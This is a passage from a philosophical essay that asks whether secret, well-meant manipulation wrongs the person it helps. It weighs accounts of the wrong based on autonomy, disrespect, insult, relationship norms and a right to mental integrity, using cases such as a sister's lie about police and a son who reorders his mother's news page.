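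Todd describes a case that shows why Frankfurt's test needs some such condition. Neuroscientists make Jones want to rob a shop, and they also make him want to have that desire. Jones acts on a desire he endorses, but it is hard to believe that he acts freely. The same doubt arises if they make him want to exercise and make him glad of that desire, because although he may be healthier, the desire is no more his own.

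In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) are less sure what to say about such cases. They imagine a neuroscientist who hates dogs and whose husband loves them. She secretly implants just enough new desires in him to make him wholeheartedly give away his schnauzer. If he later finds out, he can't easily disown these desires, because they fit with everything else he now wants. But knowing where they came from should give him a creepy feeling, especially because his wife meant him to make that choice. Martin and Strudler think he should be perplexed about whether the choice was autonomous, and that a theory with an easy answer has missed something.

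On Christman's own account, whether a desire is autonomous depends directly on how it arose. Roughly, a person's desire is autonomous if they would not have resisted its development had they been paying attention to that process, and if they can consider the process fairly rationally, with nothing interfering with their reflection.

Cohen lists setting your own alarm clock ten minutes fast among everyday manipulations. Someone who does this has approved the trick in advance, even though it works by making her feel later than she is. Now suppose her husband secretly sets the clock fast because he knows she wants to get up earlier. She hurries out of bed just the same, and she is glad to be up. The two cases are alike if we ask only whether she endorses her desire to hurry. But Christman asks whether she would have accepted the way the desire came about, and in her husband's case she might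 not have.

On historical accounts like Christman's, influence can therefore undermine a person's autonomy even when she endorses the results, but hidden help doesn't always do so. If the woman would have laughed and told her husband to leave the clock as it was, he has not undermined her autonomy. If Tonya once told Irving to do whatever it took to stop her going back, his tactic may not undermine hers either. But if she would have hated the method, it does, however grateful she is for the result.

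It is less clear why it should matter that a person was behind the influence. In discussing free will, Todd asks what difference it makes whether someone deliberately put the causes of an action in place or they were there by chance. Suppose the man with the mole comes across the sad film while flicking through television channels, feels the same dread and books the same appointment. On Christman's account, his choice is less autonomous when his wife picks the film only if he would have resisted her picking it but not resisted seeing it by chance. Most people probably do feel differently about the two cases. Christman's account accommodates that difference but doesn't explain why they are right to feel it.

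### Buss's objection

In an influential 2005 paper, the philosopher Sarah Buss gave two arguments that autonomy explains little about why manipulation is wrong. When we have a duty not to manipulate or deceive people, she wrote, this has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Her first argument is that people still choose for themselves when someone manipulates them. Manipulators usually depend on this, since their plans work only if the target makes the choice they want. In Martin and Strudler's reconstruction of the argument, which is about deception, people choose autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't stop them from doing this, so whatever is wrong with deception must be something other than a loss of autonomy.

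Whether this argument succeeds depends on what we mean by acting autonomously. Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* distinguishes several meanings. People have rational autonomy when they act on the reasons they believe are weightiest, as the brother does when he calls a taxi to avoid the police. They have personal autonomy when they guide their conduct by the values they cherish most. Buss's first argument shows that manipulated people can keep their rational autonomy. They may still lose their personal autonomy, because false beliefs can lead them to make choices that go against what they care about most.

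The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have autonomously chosen, which can plausibly count as a loss of autonomy of some kind. This is a reasonable answer to Buss about malicious lies, but it does little to answer the point about helpful ones, because the sister's lie made it easier for her brother to get what he cared about.

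Martin and Strudler reply that the more deeply people are mistaken about the facts, the less their choices express their autonomy, whether or not they get what they want. They imagine that scientists have secretly put your brain in a vat and given you the illusion of a normal life. Each morning you choose pancakes for breakfast and seem to eat them. You see the choice as justified, but you are so wrong about what you are choosing that it is hardly autonomous.

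Martin and Strudler allow two exceptions. Columbus set off for India knowing that he might be wrong about what lay across the Atlantic, but he chose his voyage autonomously because he was taking a reasonable gamble. If he had ignored the best evidence and trusted an astrologer, his choice would still have been autonomous because the mistake would have been his own fault. The brother's mistake about the police was neither a gamble nor his fault, so on this view his choice was less autonomous even though it kept him safe. The argument from autonomy requires this kind of loss, one that doesn't depend on a bad result.

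But the view covers only factual mistakes. Vera hasn't made any, and the man who watched the film has at most a misplaced feeling. The view also doesn't explain why the brother has a complaint against his sister. Martin and Strudler describe a version of the pancake case in which you fall into the vat by accident, and they think your choice is still less autonomous than one might like. If people can lose this much autonomy by accident, the loss alone doesn't give them a complaint against anybody.

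Martin and Strudler argue that betrayed trust is a better basis for a complaint. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and intentions, and then abandons her. They argue that he compromised her autonomy and wronged her by betraying her trust, because when she came to trust what he told her, she stopped judging it for herself and left that judgement to him.

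The brother trusted his sister in a similar way when he believed her about the police. She used his trust to help him, but he had trusted her to tell him the truth, not to decide what he should believe. Vera's case is harder because her son told her nothing false. He may have betrayed her trust by guiding her thinking if she let him set up the page only to make the news easier to find, but he probably didn't if she was happy to let him choose the stories.

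### Would autonomous people reject manipulation?

Buss's second argument is that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation and deception, which she calls "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship. People who want romantic love often play down their interest, hide their faults and try to make the other person miss them. If they had to avoid everything we might reasonably call manipulation, some of them might never fall in love. And if autonomous people would accept such treatment, it doesn't seem to violate their autonomy.

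Defenders of the argument from autonomy can say that the manipulation people would accept is not the wrongful kind. Todd's discussion of dating helps explain why. People who go on a date generally know what tactics to expect, so they can hardly complain if the other person's cologne affects them. They may not notice a particular tactic, but they have knowingly entered a situation where people use them. Vera did not agree to anything like that when she opened the news.

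Courtship also differs from other kinds of seduction. *Unsavory Seduction* (2009) counts courtship as innocuous but some other forms of sexual pursuit as provisionally immoral. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly on grounds of autonomy, that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even if it involves no force or fraud and doesn't take advantage of anyone's desperate circumstances. Buss's example therefore shows that some manipulation is acceptable to autonomous people, but it doesn't show that autonomy is irrelevant to their objections to other manipulation.

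Personal relationships may also be a special case. Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in them, although it still places important constraints on how people may treat each other. If so, lovers may accept some loss of autonomy because other things matter more to them, and their acceptance wouldn't show that they had lost none.

Martin and Strudler agree with Buss that deception can be harmless to autonomy, and they give an example of deception meant to benefit the person deceived. A soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband. At her request, you make up a story about needing his help at the airport, and he is delighted to find her there. Martin and Strudler think you haven't violated his autonomy, because you could reasonably see yourself as acting for his sake and you weren't correcting any defect in him. He also shared in the good you were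 aiming at, which required deception, since nobody can be surprised by something they already know.

Few of the helpful manipulators discussed so far could use this defence. The sister lied because she thought her brother was about to make a terrible decision, and he could have got home just as safely without being deceived. Irving was trying to correct Tonya's wavering. Vera's son wanted her to reason better, and he could have told her how he was ordering the stories. This doesn't prove that they undermined anyone's autonomy, because Martin and Strudler say when deception doesn't violate autonomy but don't claim that it does in every other case. But someone who thinks it is fine to deceive the soldier's husband can consistently reject paternalistic manipulation.

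### When manipulation increases autonomy

Some manipulation seems to leave people more autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that teaches her to reflect more critically and opens up new careers. Martin and Strudler find another example in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*. Beatrice and Benedick are too proud and mistrustful to admit their feelings, so their friends let each of them overhear staged conversations about how desperately the other is in love. Martin and Strudler suggest that deceptions like this can help trust develop, and that some may increase autonomy.

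If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, it seems not to be wrong in these cases. A defender of the argument could accept this and say that neither the teacher nor Irving did anything even pro tanto wrong. But then Irving would have had no moral reason to try an honest conversation first, which is hard to believe.

The encyclopedia entry suggests, as a perhaps more plausible answer, that Irving briefly reduced Tonya's autonomy while increasing it overall. The temporary loss explains why his tactic was pro tanto wrong, and the larger gain explains why it wasn't wrong on balance. The teacher's case has the same structure, since the student lost some control over one choice and gained more over many later ones.

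This answer assumes that Tonya had some autonomy to lose at that moment. One might doubt this, because she was about to go back, against her considered judgement, and acting on an urge she rejected wouldn't have been very autonomous even if Irving hadn't intervened. He can't have taken much from her except the chance to resist the urge by herself. That chance may be worth something, but people who lose it in other ways, such as when a train strike keeps them at home, don't usually feel that anything serious has happened.

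Adding up gains and losses also creates a problem, because if all that matters is how much autonomy people have, a small loss that leads to a large gain is worthwhile. Someone who walks a few minutes in the wrong direction to catch a faster train has no reason to regret the detour if she arrives sooner. Tonya's temporary loss of autonomy gives Irving a reason to prefer an honest conversation that would work equally well, because she would then have the gain without the loss. But it doesn't show that he owes her anything once she has the gain.

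To object to manipulation that increases a person's autonomy, we have to treat autonomy as something that others must leave to her, even when interfering would give her more of it. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who hold this view won't accept an overall gain in autonomy as a justification. They may agree with Massimo Renzo that manipulators impose an end on people even when those people already share it.

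### If autonomy is part of a good life

So far we have considered what Tonya gained separately from what happened to her autonomy, but many philosophers think that autonomy is one of the things that make a life go well. John Stuart Mill called individuality one of the elements of well-being in *On Liberty*, and he thought that people who let others choose their plan of life were missing something valuable, however good the plan. If that is right, manipulation that undermines autonomy makes people's lives worse in one respect, whether or not they find out.

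On this view, Tonya's safety is still good for her, but she has lost some autonomy, and whether she is better off depends on which matters more. She almost certainly is better off, since an abusive partner would threaten both her safety and her autonomy. But suppose a friend secretly manipulates you into choosing a slightly better phone contract. If even a small loss of autonomy is worse for you than paying a few pounds more each month, your friend has harmed you while trying to help.

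If losing autonomy is itself a harm, a welfarist could accept the argument from autonomy and count that loss among the other harms of manipulation. The loss is certain even if everything goes to plan, so the objection doesn't depend on risk. But it doesn't show that manipulation is wrong apart from the harm it does. When the benefits are large enough, a welfarist can conclude that the person has gained on balance and has no complaint.

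How much people lose in this way depends on what is valuable about autonomy. Mill's claim is most persuasive about whole lives, or large parts of them. It applies naturally to the woman whose husband managed her moods for ten years. It is much less obvious that one sad film makes a man's life noticeably worse. If the teacher's student has more control over her life afterwards, she may have gained well-being from greater autonomy as well as from her career.

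It is also not clear that the loss could explain the man's complaint against his wife. The film would have affected his thinking in the same way if he had come across it by chance. We could say he loses something only when another person steers him, because being free from such steering is part of what makes a life good. But then what his wife did to him is what makes his life worse, and we still need to know why she shouldn't have done it.

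## Whether helpful manipulation disrespects the person

The wife of the man with the mole could have told him that moles like his sometimes turn out to be cancer. He could have agreed, argued or changed the subject, and he might still have booked his appointment. Instead, she chose the sad film because she expected it to make him book one. Many philosophers would call this disrespectful, regardless of how it affected his health, because she manipulated him when she could have talked to him about the risk.

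### Reasons as levers

This objection draws on Kant, who held that people deserve respect because they can act on reasons. Unlike a thermostat, which simply responds to the cold, a person can ask whether the cold is a good reason to light the fire and decide that it isn't. We respect this ability when we give people reasons and let them judge how good those reasons are. Manipulators choose what to say or do for its effect. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator is "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If a bad reason will move his target as well as a good one, he is willing to use it. On this view, he fails to respect her ability to judge reasons, even if she will be glad of the result. Thomas Hill finds the same idea in Kant's discussion of the duty to respect others. On Hill's reading,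 Kant thinks we should try to reason with people rather than manipulate them by nonrational techniques.

The sister who lied about the police fits this description. She mentioned them because the thought would move her brother, and she didn't care that there weren't any. But caring about effects isn't disrespectful in itself. A doctor picks the words her patient will find easiest to follow, and a teacher starts with the example her pupils are most likely to remember. They would drop the explanation or the example if they learned it was false, whereas the sister told her story knowing it was false.

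Following Kant too closely here would be a mistake. The encyclopedia entry warns that his idea of rational agency is very intellectual, and that if respect means treating people as reasoners of that kind, we may have to stop appealing to their feelings. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* gives examples that no sensible account should condemn, such as a husband who lights candles for his wife, or a horror film that uses sudden cuts and tense music. According to the paper, influencing someone's emotions is innocent when she is open to being moved in that way by the person doing it, and that person pays attention to whether she still is. The husband can blow out the candles if he sees that his wife isn't enjoying them. The man with the mole was willing to watch a sad film, but he didn't know that his wife was using it to get him to a doctor, so he couldn't show her that he minded.

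Vera's son is only partly like Mills's manipulator. He cares which news reports are well supported, so he doesn't see the reasons on the page merely as tools for influencing his mother. But he does treat her attention as a mechanism, because he relies on people's tendency to read whatever is at the top. In *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, Kitsik discusses a similar practice, which she calls paternalistic cognitive engineering, in which philosophers try to improve other people's inferences and attention by shaping their concepts. They rely on assumptions about how people's minds work instead of persuading, informing or consulting them. Kitsik thinks the targets could reasonably feel that this violates their sovereignty over how they form beliefs. Vera could make the same complaint while granting that her son had given her only good reasons.

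### What people could have agreed to

Kant's example of using someone is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender can't agree to this arrangement, because if he knew about it he wouldn't be making a loan. Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, two influential interpreters of Kant, have developed this thought into a test of whether people could have agreed to what someone else was really doing to them. People can agree only if they have a chance to accept or refuse, and they have no such chance when a scheme works only because they don't know about it.

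The sister's lie fails this test. If she had told her brother that she was going to make up a story about police to get him into a taxi, he wouldn't have believed the story, so there would have been no deception for him to agree to.

The film and the reordered news don't depend on secrecy as the sister's scheme does. A sad film can leave a man gloomy even if he knows why his wife picked it, and Vera would probably still read the top story first if her son told her how he had arranged the page. Both could have agreed, but nobody asked them. If a scheme is disrespectful only when it needs secrecy, Vera has less to complain about than the brother. Yet her son's secrecy seems harder to excuse than the sister's, because he could have achieved as much without it. A better test may be whether the person had a chance to refuse, which Vera did not.

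But someone who walks into her own surprise party hasn't had a chance to refuse it either, and hardly anyone thinks the party wrongs her. People can agree beforehand to a type of treatment without knowing the details, as Tonya would have done if she had told Irving to do whatever it took. Most people who get a surprise party never gave that kind of agreement, though. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* suggests that we shouldn't stage a hidden intervention unless we have good enough reason to presume that the person would welcome it in theory.

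That principle depends on what people would have agreed to, not merely what they could have agreed to. It is also easy to abuse, because a helper may assume that anyone who ends up pleased would have said yes. To prevent this, the presumed consent has to cover the method as well as the result, and it has to rest on what the person thought before the help began. Irving may know that Tonya wants to stay away from her partner without knowing whether she would want Irving to frighten her.

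### Using people for their own good

Kant's rule is that we must never treat people merely as means. A salesman who plays on a customer's vanity to earn a commission plainly breaks it. It is harder to see how a wife breaks it when she manipulates her husband for the sake of his health, because he wants to be healthy too. She has made his end her own, and Kant thought we had a duty to promote other people's happiness.

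Massimo Renzo tries to answer this in "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses. Like Buss, he holds that manipulators depend on their targets' ability to choose, but he thinks this is what makes manipulation objectionable. In his view, manipulators take over people's capacity to act on reasons and use it to make them do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Kant considers that capacity central to our humanity, so exploiting it is a very clear way of using someone's humanity as a means.

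Renzo accepts that a paternalistic manipulator makes the other person's happiness his own end, but argues that the manipulator doesn't treat her as free to choose whether or how to pursue her ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes, where "my end" is that you get what you want.

We can tell Renzo's two ends apart when the person being helped changes their mind. Suppose you are training for a marathon and your friend badly wants you to finish it. Then you decide you would rather have your evenings back. If your friend only wanted to help you with your plan, he now has nothing to help with. But suppose he falsely tells you that the charity has already spent the money your sponsors promised. Then he had his own plan all along, which was that you should run, though nobody noticed while you both wanted the same thing.

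Derek Parfit suggested that we respect people's autonomy by helping them achieve their aims, including aims they have no good reason to have. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* replies that if people have some terrible plan, we generally respect them by letting them get on with it, perhaps after telling them our concerns. If that is right, we can respect people without sharing their ends. The example of the wife also shows that sharing someone's ends is not enough to respect them.

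Tonya, however, hasn't changed her mind. If Irving would have stopped once she calmly reconsidered and decided to return, he wasn't holding her to a plan of his own. Renzo could reply that she was also entitled to choose how to stay away, for instance by spending a week with her sister, and that Irving took that choice from her. That is an imposition, but a small one for somebody in danger.

The word "imposing" is also a problem. Nobody thinks a piano teacher imposes an end on her pupils by wanting them to pass their exams and working hard to make it happen. Irving's wish that Tonya should stay away becomes an imposition only when he acts on it by interfering with how she responds to reasons. Renzo's argument therefore depends on showing that this kind of interference is objectionable, and the point about ends adds less than it seems to. The argument also leaves Vera without a complaint,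 because her son helped her respond to reasons better and so, by Renzo's definition, didn't manipulate her.

### Help that nobody asked for

If it is wrong to impose on people the end of getting what they want, some open help might be wrong too. Suppose the wife leaves out the film, books the appointment herself and tells her husband to be there on Thursday. She has the same end as before, and he still hasn't asked for her help. But help is an imposition when people have no chance to refuse it, and he can cancel the appointment or tell her to stop fussing, so she has hardly imposed anything on him.

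Hidden help is usually like that, but open help can be too. Suppose a man's mother-in-law rearranges his kitchen while he is out. She makes no secret of it, and everything is now easier to reach, but he can fairly complain that she should have asked. Renzo's argument seems to count against her as well as against secret helpers. This isn't a reason to reject the argument, because the man's complaint is much like Vera's.

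Force is a more drastic kind of open help. The sister could have taken her brother's car keys while he watched. Cholbi (2016) finds two different ideas in John Stuart Mill's remarks against paternalism. Some suggest that paternalism targets people's liberty, their capacity to act as they want, while others emphasise that certain ways of influencing people are wrong. If liberty is what matters, taking the keys is worse than lying, because it leaves the brother unable to drive. If the means matter, the lie may be worse, because he would know that his sister had taken his keys and could confront her, whereas the lie leaves him thinking that taking a taxi was his own shrewd decision.

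Sunstein says that, on Kantian grounds, manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, one of which is that they insult people's dignity.

### The insult

The charge that manipulation insults people is different from the charge that it uses them, because we can insult people without using them. Seana Shiffrin, Jonathan Quong and Nicolas Cornell each explain what is wrong with paternalism roughly in terms of insult. They put different weight on the helper's motive, his low opinion of the other person's ability to choose, and the message his act conveys. But all three think a paternalist treats someone's judgement as inferior to his own about something that is hers to decide.

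Sometimes the person's judgement really is inferior. The brother is too drunk to judge whether he can drive, and telling him so would hardly insult him. But being right about people's abilities doesn't always entitle us to act on it. Suppose you are losing a game of chess and a grandmaster leans over and moves your bishop for you. You both know the move is better than the one you would have made, but you can still object, because it is your game. The grandmaster insulted you by acting as if being a better player gave him the right to choose your move, even though he judged your ability correctly. Similarly, the man with the mole could admit that his wife is a much better judge of when he should see a doctor, and still object to the film. The brother has a weaker objection because drunk drivers endanger other people, so the decision wasn't his alone.

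A helper may avoid much of the insult if he thinks his own reasoning is just as bad. Imagine a couple who know that everyone puts off going to the doctor, and who regularly trick each other into going. Neither looks down on the other, so much of the insult seems to disappear. But a helper who thinks everyone reasons badly must still trust his own reasoning about the case in front of him, or he wouldn't act on it, and he acts without hearing what the other person thinks.

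Worries about irrationality can also reflect contempt for particular people. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about sales and advertising practices they considered manipulative. According to the encyclopedia entry, Sarah Skwire suggested that they called the practices manipulative because they thought the customers' choices too irrational to explain in any other way. She said this showed the economists' contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they were.

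The insult theory has a harder time explaining what is wrong with manipulation that nobody discovers. Insults normally convey something, and a manipulator who keeps his secret conveys nothing to his target. If the wrong lies in the message, Vera's son wronged her less by keeping his secret than he would have if she had caught him, which few critics of hidden influence would accept. If it lies in his low opinion of her judgement, he would have wronged her just by holding that opinion, even if he had never touched the page.

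A more promising idea is that an act can be insulting because of what people would rightly think of it if they knew. If Vera's daughter learned about the page, she might say that her brother was treating their mother like a child, but she would say so because he had taken over a decision that was Vera's. Like the householder's outrage at the stranger who napped in his bed, her complaint is justified only if the act was already wrong for some other reason.

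The insult theory can also draw on the idea that some interferences are more serious than others. In *Identity Threat*, an essay from the London School of Economics, Tina tries to keep Ursula from even considering one option. The essay argues that Ursula has more reason to resent this than to resent interference with how she carries out a choice she has already made. Anyone who shares her goal has reason to pursue it efficiently, but what she thinks worth considering is closer to her understanding of what she values and why.

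By that standard, the brother has fairly little to resent, because he already wanted to get home safely and his sister only influenced how he did it. Vera has more to resent, because her son influenced what she noticed and thought worth her time, though he didn't remove any stories and so did less than Tina. Judging the seriousness of their complaints by how mistaken each person was would give the opposite result, because the brother was mistaken about the police and Vera wasn't mistaken about anything.

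### Amélie and the people she helps

Several of these objections apply to Amélie, whose secret good deeds *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* describes as more creepy than cute. If what she tells the widow about her husband is false, the widow couldn't have agreed to the deception and still been comforted. The widow presumably wanted her husband to have cared about her, and Amélie could give her only the belief that he had. Amélie also decided, without asking, that the widow was better off with a comforting story. The two people Amélie brings together have less to object to because, as the paper points out, they have ample opportunity to walk away from each other, though not to refuse her scheming.

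The paper uses another example to explain why the complaint belongs to the people Amélie helps. Frank steals a pair of sapphire earrings and gives them to a new acquaintance, Jane, who likes them very much. He has wronged the owner of the earrings, not Jane, who has benefited. If Amélie had only broken a general rule against meddling, the widow would be like Jane, who can disapprove of what Frank did but isn't its victim. The arguments about levers, means and insults all avoid this result, because they describe something the manipulator does to the person he manipulates.

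According to the paper, Amélie's fault lies in her attitude. She treats people as playthings, arranging their surroundings and meetings like a film director so that they will feel and behave in specific ways. She has little sense that they have minds and lives of their own. The paper uses the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between engaging with people as people and viewing them from outside as things to be managed, and it holds that manipulators do too much managing. It adds that this attitude is dangerous. When Amélie comes to dislike a bullying greengrocer, she swaps his slippers for a smaller pair, unscrews his door handles and nearly drives him mad.

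The greengrocer's story is some evidence that managing people for their own good may lead to managing them for worse reasons, but that is a point about risk. The attitude is also probably not always present. On the paper's account, an act counts as manipulative only if the person doing it is manipulative or temporarily in a manipulative frame of mind. The sister was frightened for a brother she loved, and it seems unfair to say that she saw him as a plaything, so if he has a complaint, it has to be about what she did rather than her attitude.

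Marcia Baron also considers manipulativeness a vice. She follows Aristotle, who held that each virtue lies between two opposite vices. Manipulative people go too far in influencing others, or do it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is holding back too much, and one of Baron's examples is failing to stop someone from driving home drunk. On her account, the sister deserves credit for stepping in. The account also explains why picking one sad film seems much less serious than managing somebody's moods for ten years.

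The encyclopedia entry raises doubts about whether this account can distinguish manipulation from other kinds of excessive influence, such as continuing to give somebody good arguments after she has asked you to stop. The account also doesn't explain why Tonya would have a complaint. If a miser pays everybody exactly what he owes them, nobody has a claim against him, however mean he is. Similarly, if Irving is too fond of managing people, that is a fault in his character, but it doesn't follow that he owed Tonya different treatment.

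Patricia Greenspan's suggestion better explains complaints. She holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary. A husband may expect his wife to manage him to some extent but be appalled if his doctor did the same. If Tonya relied on Irving as the one friend who always told her the truth plainly, he violated the terms of their friendship, though a different friend might have done the same thing without violating theirs.

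Sometimes the terms on which people deal with each other are unfair. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women who couldn't pursue their ends openly, and that one argument for it is that people in a subordinate position have few other options. The paper on Amélie also notes that we tend to be more forgiving of manipulation by people whom others treat as playthings. The woman who got her father's friend to suggest a check-up did so because her father never listened to her, so he can hardly demand that she speak openly to him.

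Greenspan's suggestion has less clear implications for strangers. Amélie hardly knows the people she helps, which is part of why the paper calls her presumptuous. There may therefore be no relationship whose terms she could violate. If the widow still has a complaint, people must owe one another something even without a relationship, and we need a different explanation of what they owe.

### Is manipulation even a little wrong?

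The objections so far suggest that helpful manipulation needs at least some justification. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation as such is not even pro tanto wrong. He argues first that no feature that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad, because it is indispensable to a good human life. He calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, overcome psychological barriers and understand one another when rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse.

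The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions one kind of case Cohen has in mind, calming people's insecurities by non-rational means so that they can get along. Suppose a host notices that a guest is shy. He seats her next to the most easygoing person in the room and asks about her garden, because he knows that talking about it relaxes her. It would be absurd for him to feel guilty. According to the entry, Cohen thinks manipulation seems bad only because its most extreme examples are bad.

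Cohen's first argument doesn't rule out that every case of manipulation is wrong for some reason, even if no single reason applies to them all. One case might be wrong because it is deceptive and another because it is exploitative, just as every case of food poisoning has a cause though no single germ causes them all. To rule this out, Cohen needs a case of manipulation that isn't wrong at all.

The shy guest may be such a case, but many people would deny that the host is manipulating her. Cohen uses the word broadly, and the encyclopedia entry points out that if we define "manipulation" as morally neutral, we still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. So Cohen could be right about the host without having shown that Irving didn't wrong Tonya.

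Cohen seems to be right about cases like that of the host and his nervous guest. One could answer his second argument by pointing out that indispensable things can still need justification. Surgery saves lives, but surgeons need a good reason to cut people open, and they shouldn't do it if a pill would work just as well. If manipulation is like surgery, the host has some reason to be open with his guest whenever that would relax her equally well. But this is hard to believe, because telling her that she looks nervous and that he is going to put her at ease would be no more respectful than asking about her garden, and might well be less.

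Baron can agree with him about the host, because she thinks the presumption against manipulation is sometimes completely defeated. Guests expect a host to put them at ease, and most would be glad he had. It is harder to say this about Tonya, because an honest conversation would have been better if it had worked. Irving hid his method, but the host didn't announce his either, so the difference is probably that Tonya had a serious decision to make about her own life, while the guest was only making conversation. Suppose the host thinks the guest's job is bad for her, and once she is relaxed he plays on her insecurities until she decides to resign. She could then complain much as Tonya could, even if he was right about the job.

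## Whether people have a right against hidden influence on their minds

A woman who understands her condition decides against an operation. Her surgeon performs it anyway while she is under anaesthetic for something else. The operation cures her, but he has still wronged her, because it was up to her whether anyone operated. She doesn't have to show that he looked down on her or that her later choices were less autonomous. If people have a similar right over their minds, Tonya and Vera may have the same kind of complaint.

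The right over the body depends very little on harm. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, imagine an intruder who creeps into your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile salt water, which has no noticeable effect. He wrongs you by coming in, and the injection wrongs you further. English law is similarly strict with doctors. A textbook they quote describes touching a patient without her consent, "however benevolently", as prima facie unlawful.

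To find out whether the mind has its own protection, separate from the body's, Douglas and Forsberg compare two drugs that a well-meaning barista might slip into a regular customer's coffee. One is a mild antidepressant that lifts his mood for a few hours. The other is an asthma drug that helps him breathe more easily for about as long. Both interfere with his body about equally, but Douglas and Forsberg think giving him the antidepressant is more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. They suggest this is because it also interferes with his mind.

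The antidepressant may bother us because it could mislead a man about his life. If he feels cheerful all morning, he may take it as a sign that his new job suits him, whereas easier breathing is less likely to mislead him in this way. If that is what bothers us, we can explain the worry without a special right.

### Lucien's gloom

In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas (2024) uses a case without such side effects. Your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he is asleep, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. He feels much better for a week. As you knew beforehand, the current has no other effects except those that come from his better mood. Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien and tries to work out how.

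Influencing someone without giving him a chance to refuse does not by itself wrong him. Nobody needs a stranger's permission to compliment his outfit or point out a beautiful sunset, although both affect his state of mind. Douglas concludes that we are entitled to refuse only things we already have some other right against, so he looks for that right.

Perhaps you wrong Lucien by reducing his control over his mood. To test this, Douglas supposes that a brain tumour fixes Lucien's gloom at a level he can't change. Lucien then has no control to lose, but you still seem to wrong him. Or perhaps you wrong him by making his mood depend on someone else's interference. Douglas therefore imagines that a malicious barista has been drugging Lucien's coffee to make him gloomy, so his mood already depended on someone else. Or perhaps you interfere with Lucien's reasoning about his own life, since a more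 cheerful man may take up a hobby or get back in touch with his friends. Douglas then imagines that the barista's drug affects only Lucien's dreams, which he never remembers. In them he lies on his back watching clouds and feels rather gloomy. Your current makes the dreams slightly less gloomy and has no effect on his waking life.

Douglas thinks you still wrong Lucien, at least mildly. Putting electrodes on his scalp infringes his right over his body, but Douglas doesn't think this accounts for the whole wrong. If the current had altered Lucien's brain just as much without changing anything he experienced, it would have seemed less intrusive. Douglas concludes that a separate right against interference with the mind best explains the difference.

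This argument is useful for judging hidden help because Lucien benefits in every version and you know that nothing will go wrong. But it is only as strong as our intuition that changing his dreams wrongs him. Once we set aside the electrodes and the creeping about at night, making a forgotten dream less gloomy isn't obviously wrong. A reader who sees nothing wrong with it can say that you wronged Lucien in the earlier versions by interfering with his reasoning or his control over his life. It is also hard to believe that passing a current through a sleeping man's brain is safe, even if the story says it is.

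Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), adds an argument from self-ownership. If we own ourselves, we own our minds, and if we own our minds, we have a right against interference with them. This right would cover helpful interference too, just as you can object when your neighbour repaints your front door without asking, even if it looks better. Self-ownership also explains why the complaint is yours rather than the public's.

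But owning something doesn't settle what counts as interfering with it. You own your garden, but your neighbour may let the smell of his baking drift across it. Minds are far more open to other people's influence than gardens are, so someone who believes in self-ownership still has to work out which influences violate it. Welfarists can also accept ownership rules on the grounds that they make people's lives go better, while denying that breaking such a rule is wrong in itself.

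### Which influences infringe the right

Many ways of changing people's minds don't infringe Douglas's right. Using an electric current to make a woman believe that it will rain interferes with her mind, while telling her the forecast or pointing to dark clouds only influences it. In 2024 Douglas relied on one clear kind of interference, changing someone's mental states by purely physical means such as currents or drugs. The book *Protecting Minds* covers more. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) summarises the right as one against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons bearing on the change. The current would make the woman expect rain even in a drought. Pointing at the sky wouldn't work if the sky were clear, and she would change her mind again if she learned that the clouds were smoke.

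On this account, some psychological methods infringe the right too. Douglas's examples are subliminal images and loot boxes, which are virtual boxes of unpredictable prizes that can condition people to keep playing a computer game. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog post *New Book*, he compares them to a doctor who vaccinates you without your consent and a stranger who strokes the back of your neck on a packed train. We readily call these trespasses on the body, and he thinks perhaps we should see loot boxes and subliminal images as trespasses on the mind.

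So Douglas's right isn't really a right against hidden influence. Players can see loot boxes, even if they don't notice how the boxes affect them. The woman who got her father's friend to suggest a check-up kept her part secret, but she didn't infringe this right, because her father heard an honest argument and could judge it for himself.

The right also differs from the right against manipulation that Sunstein has proposed. Douglas points out that a neuroscientist who secretly alters your beliefs may not count as manipulating you on Noggle's account if there is nothing wrong with the beliefs she gives you, but she has still interfered with your mind. So the right could give people a complaint even against someone who improves their thinking.

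A change to someone's mind must be significant to infringe their right over it. Similarly, waving a hand close enough to stir the hairs on someone's arm doesn't infringe their right over their body. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) points out that without such a threshold, a legal right over the mind would cover ordinary conversations that leave people anxious, disappointed or angry.

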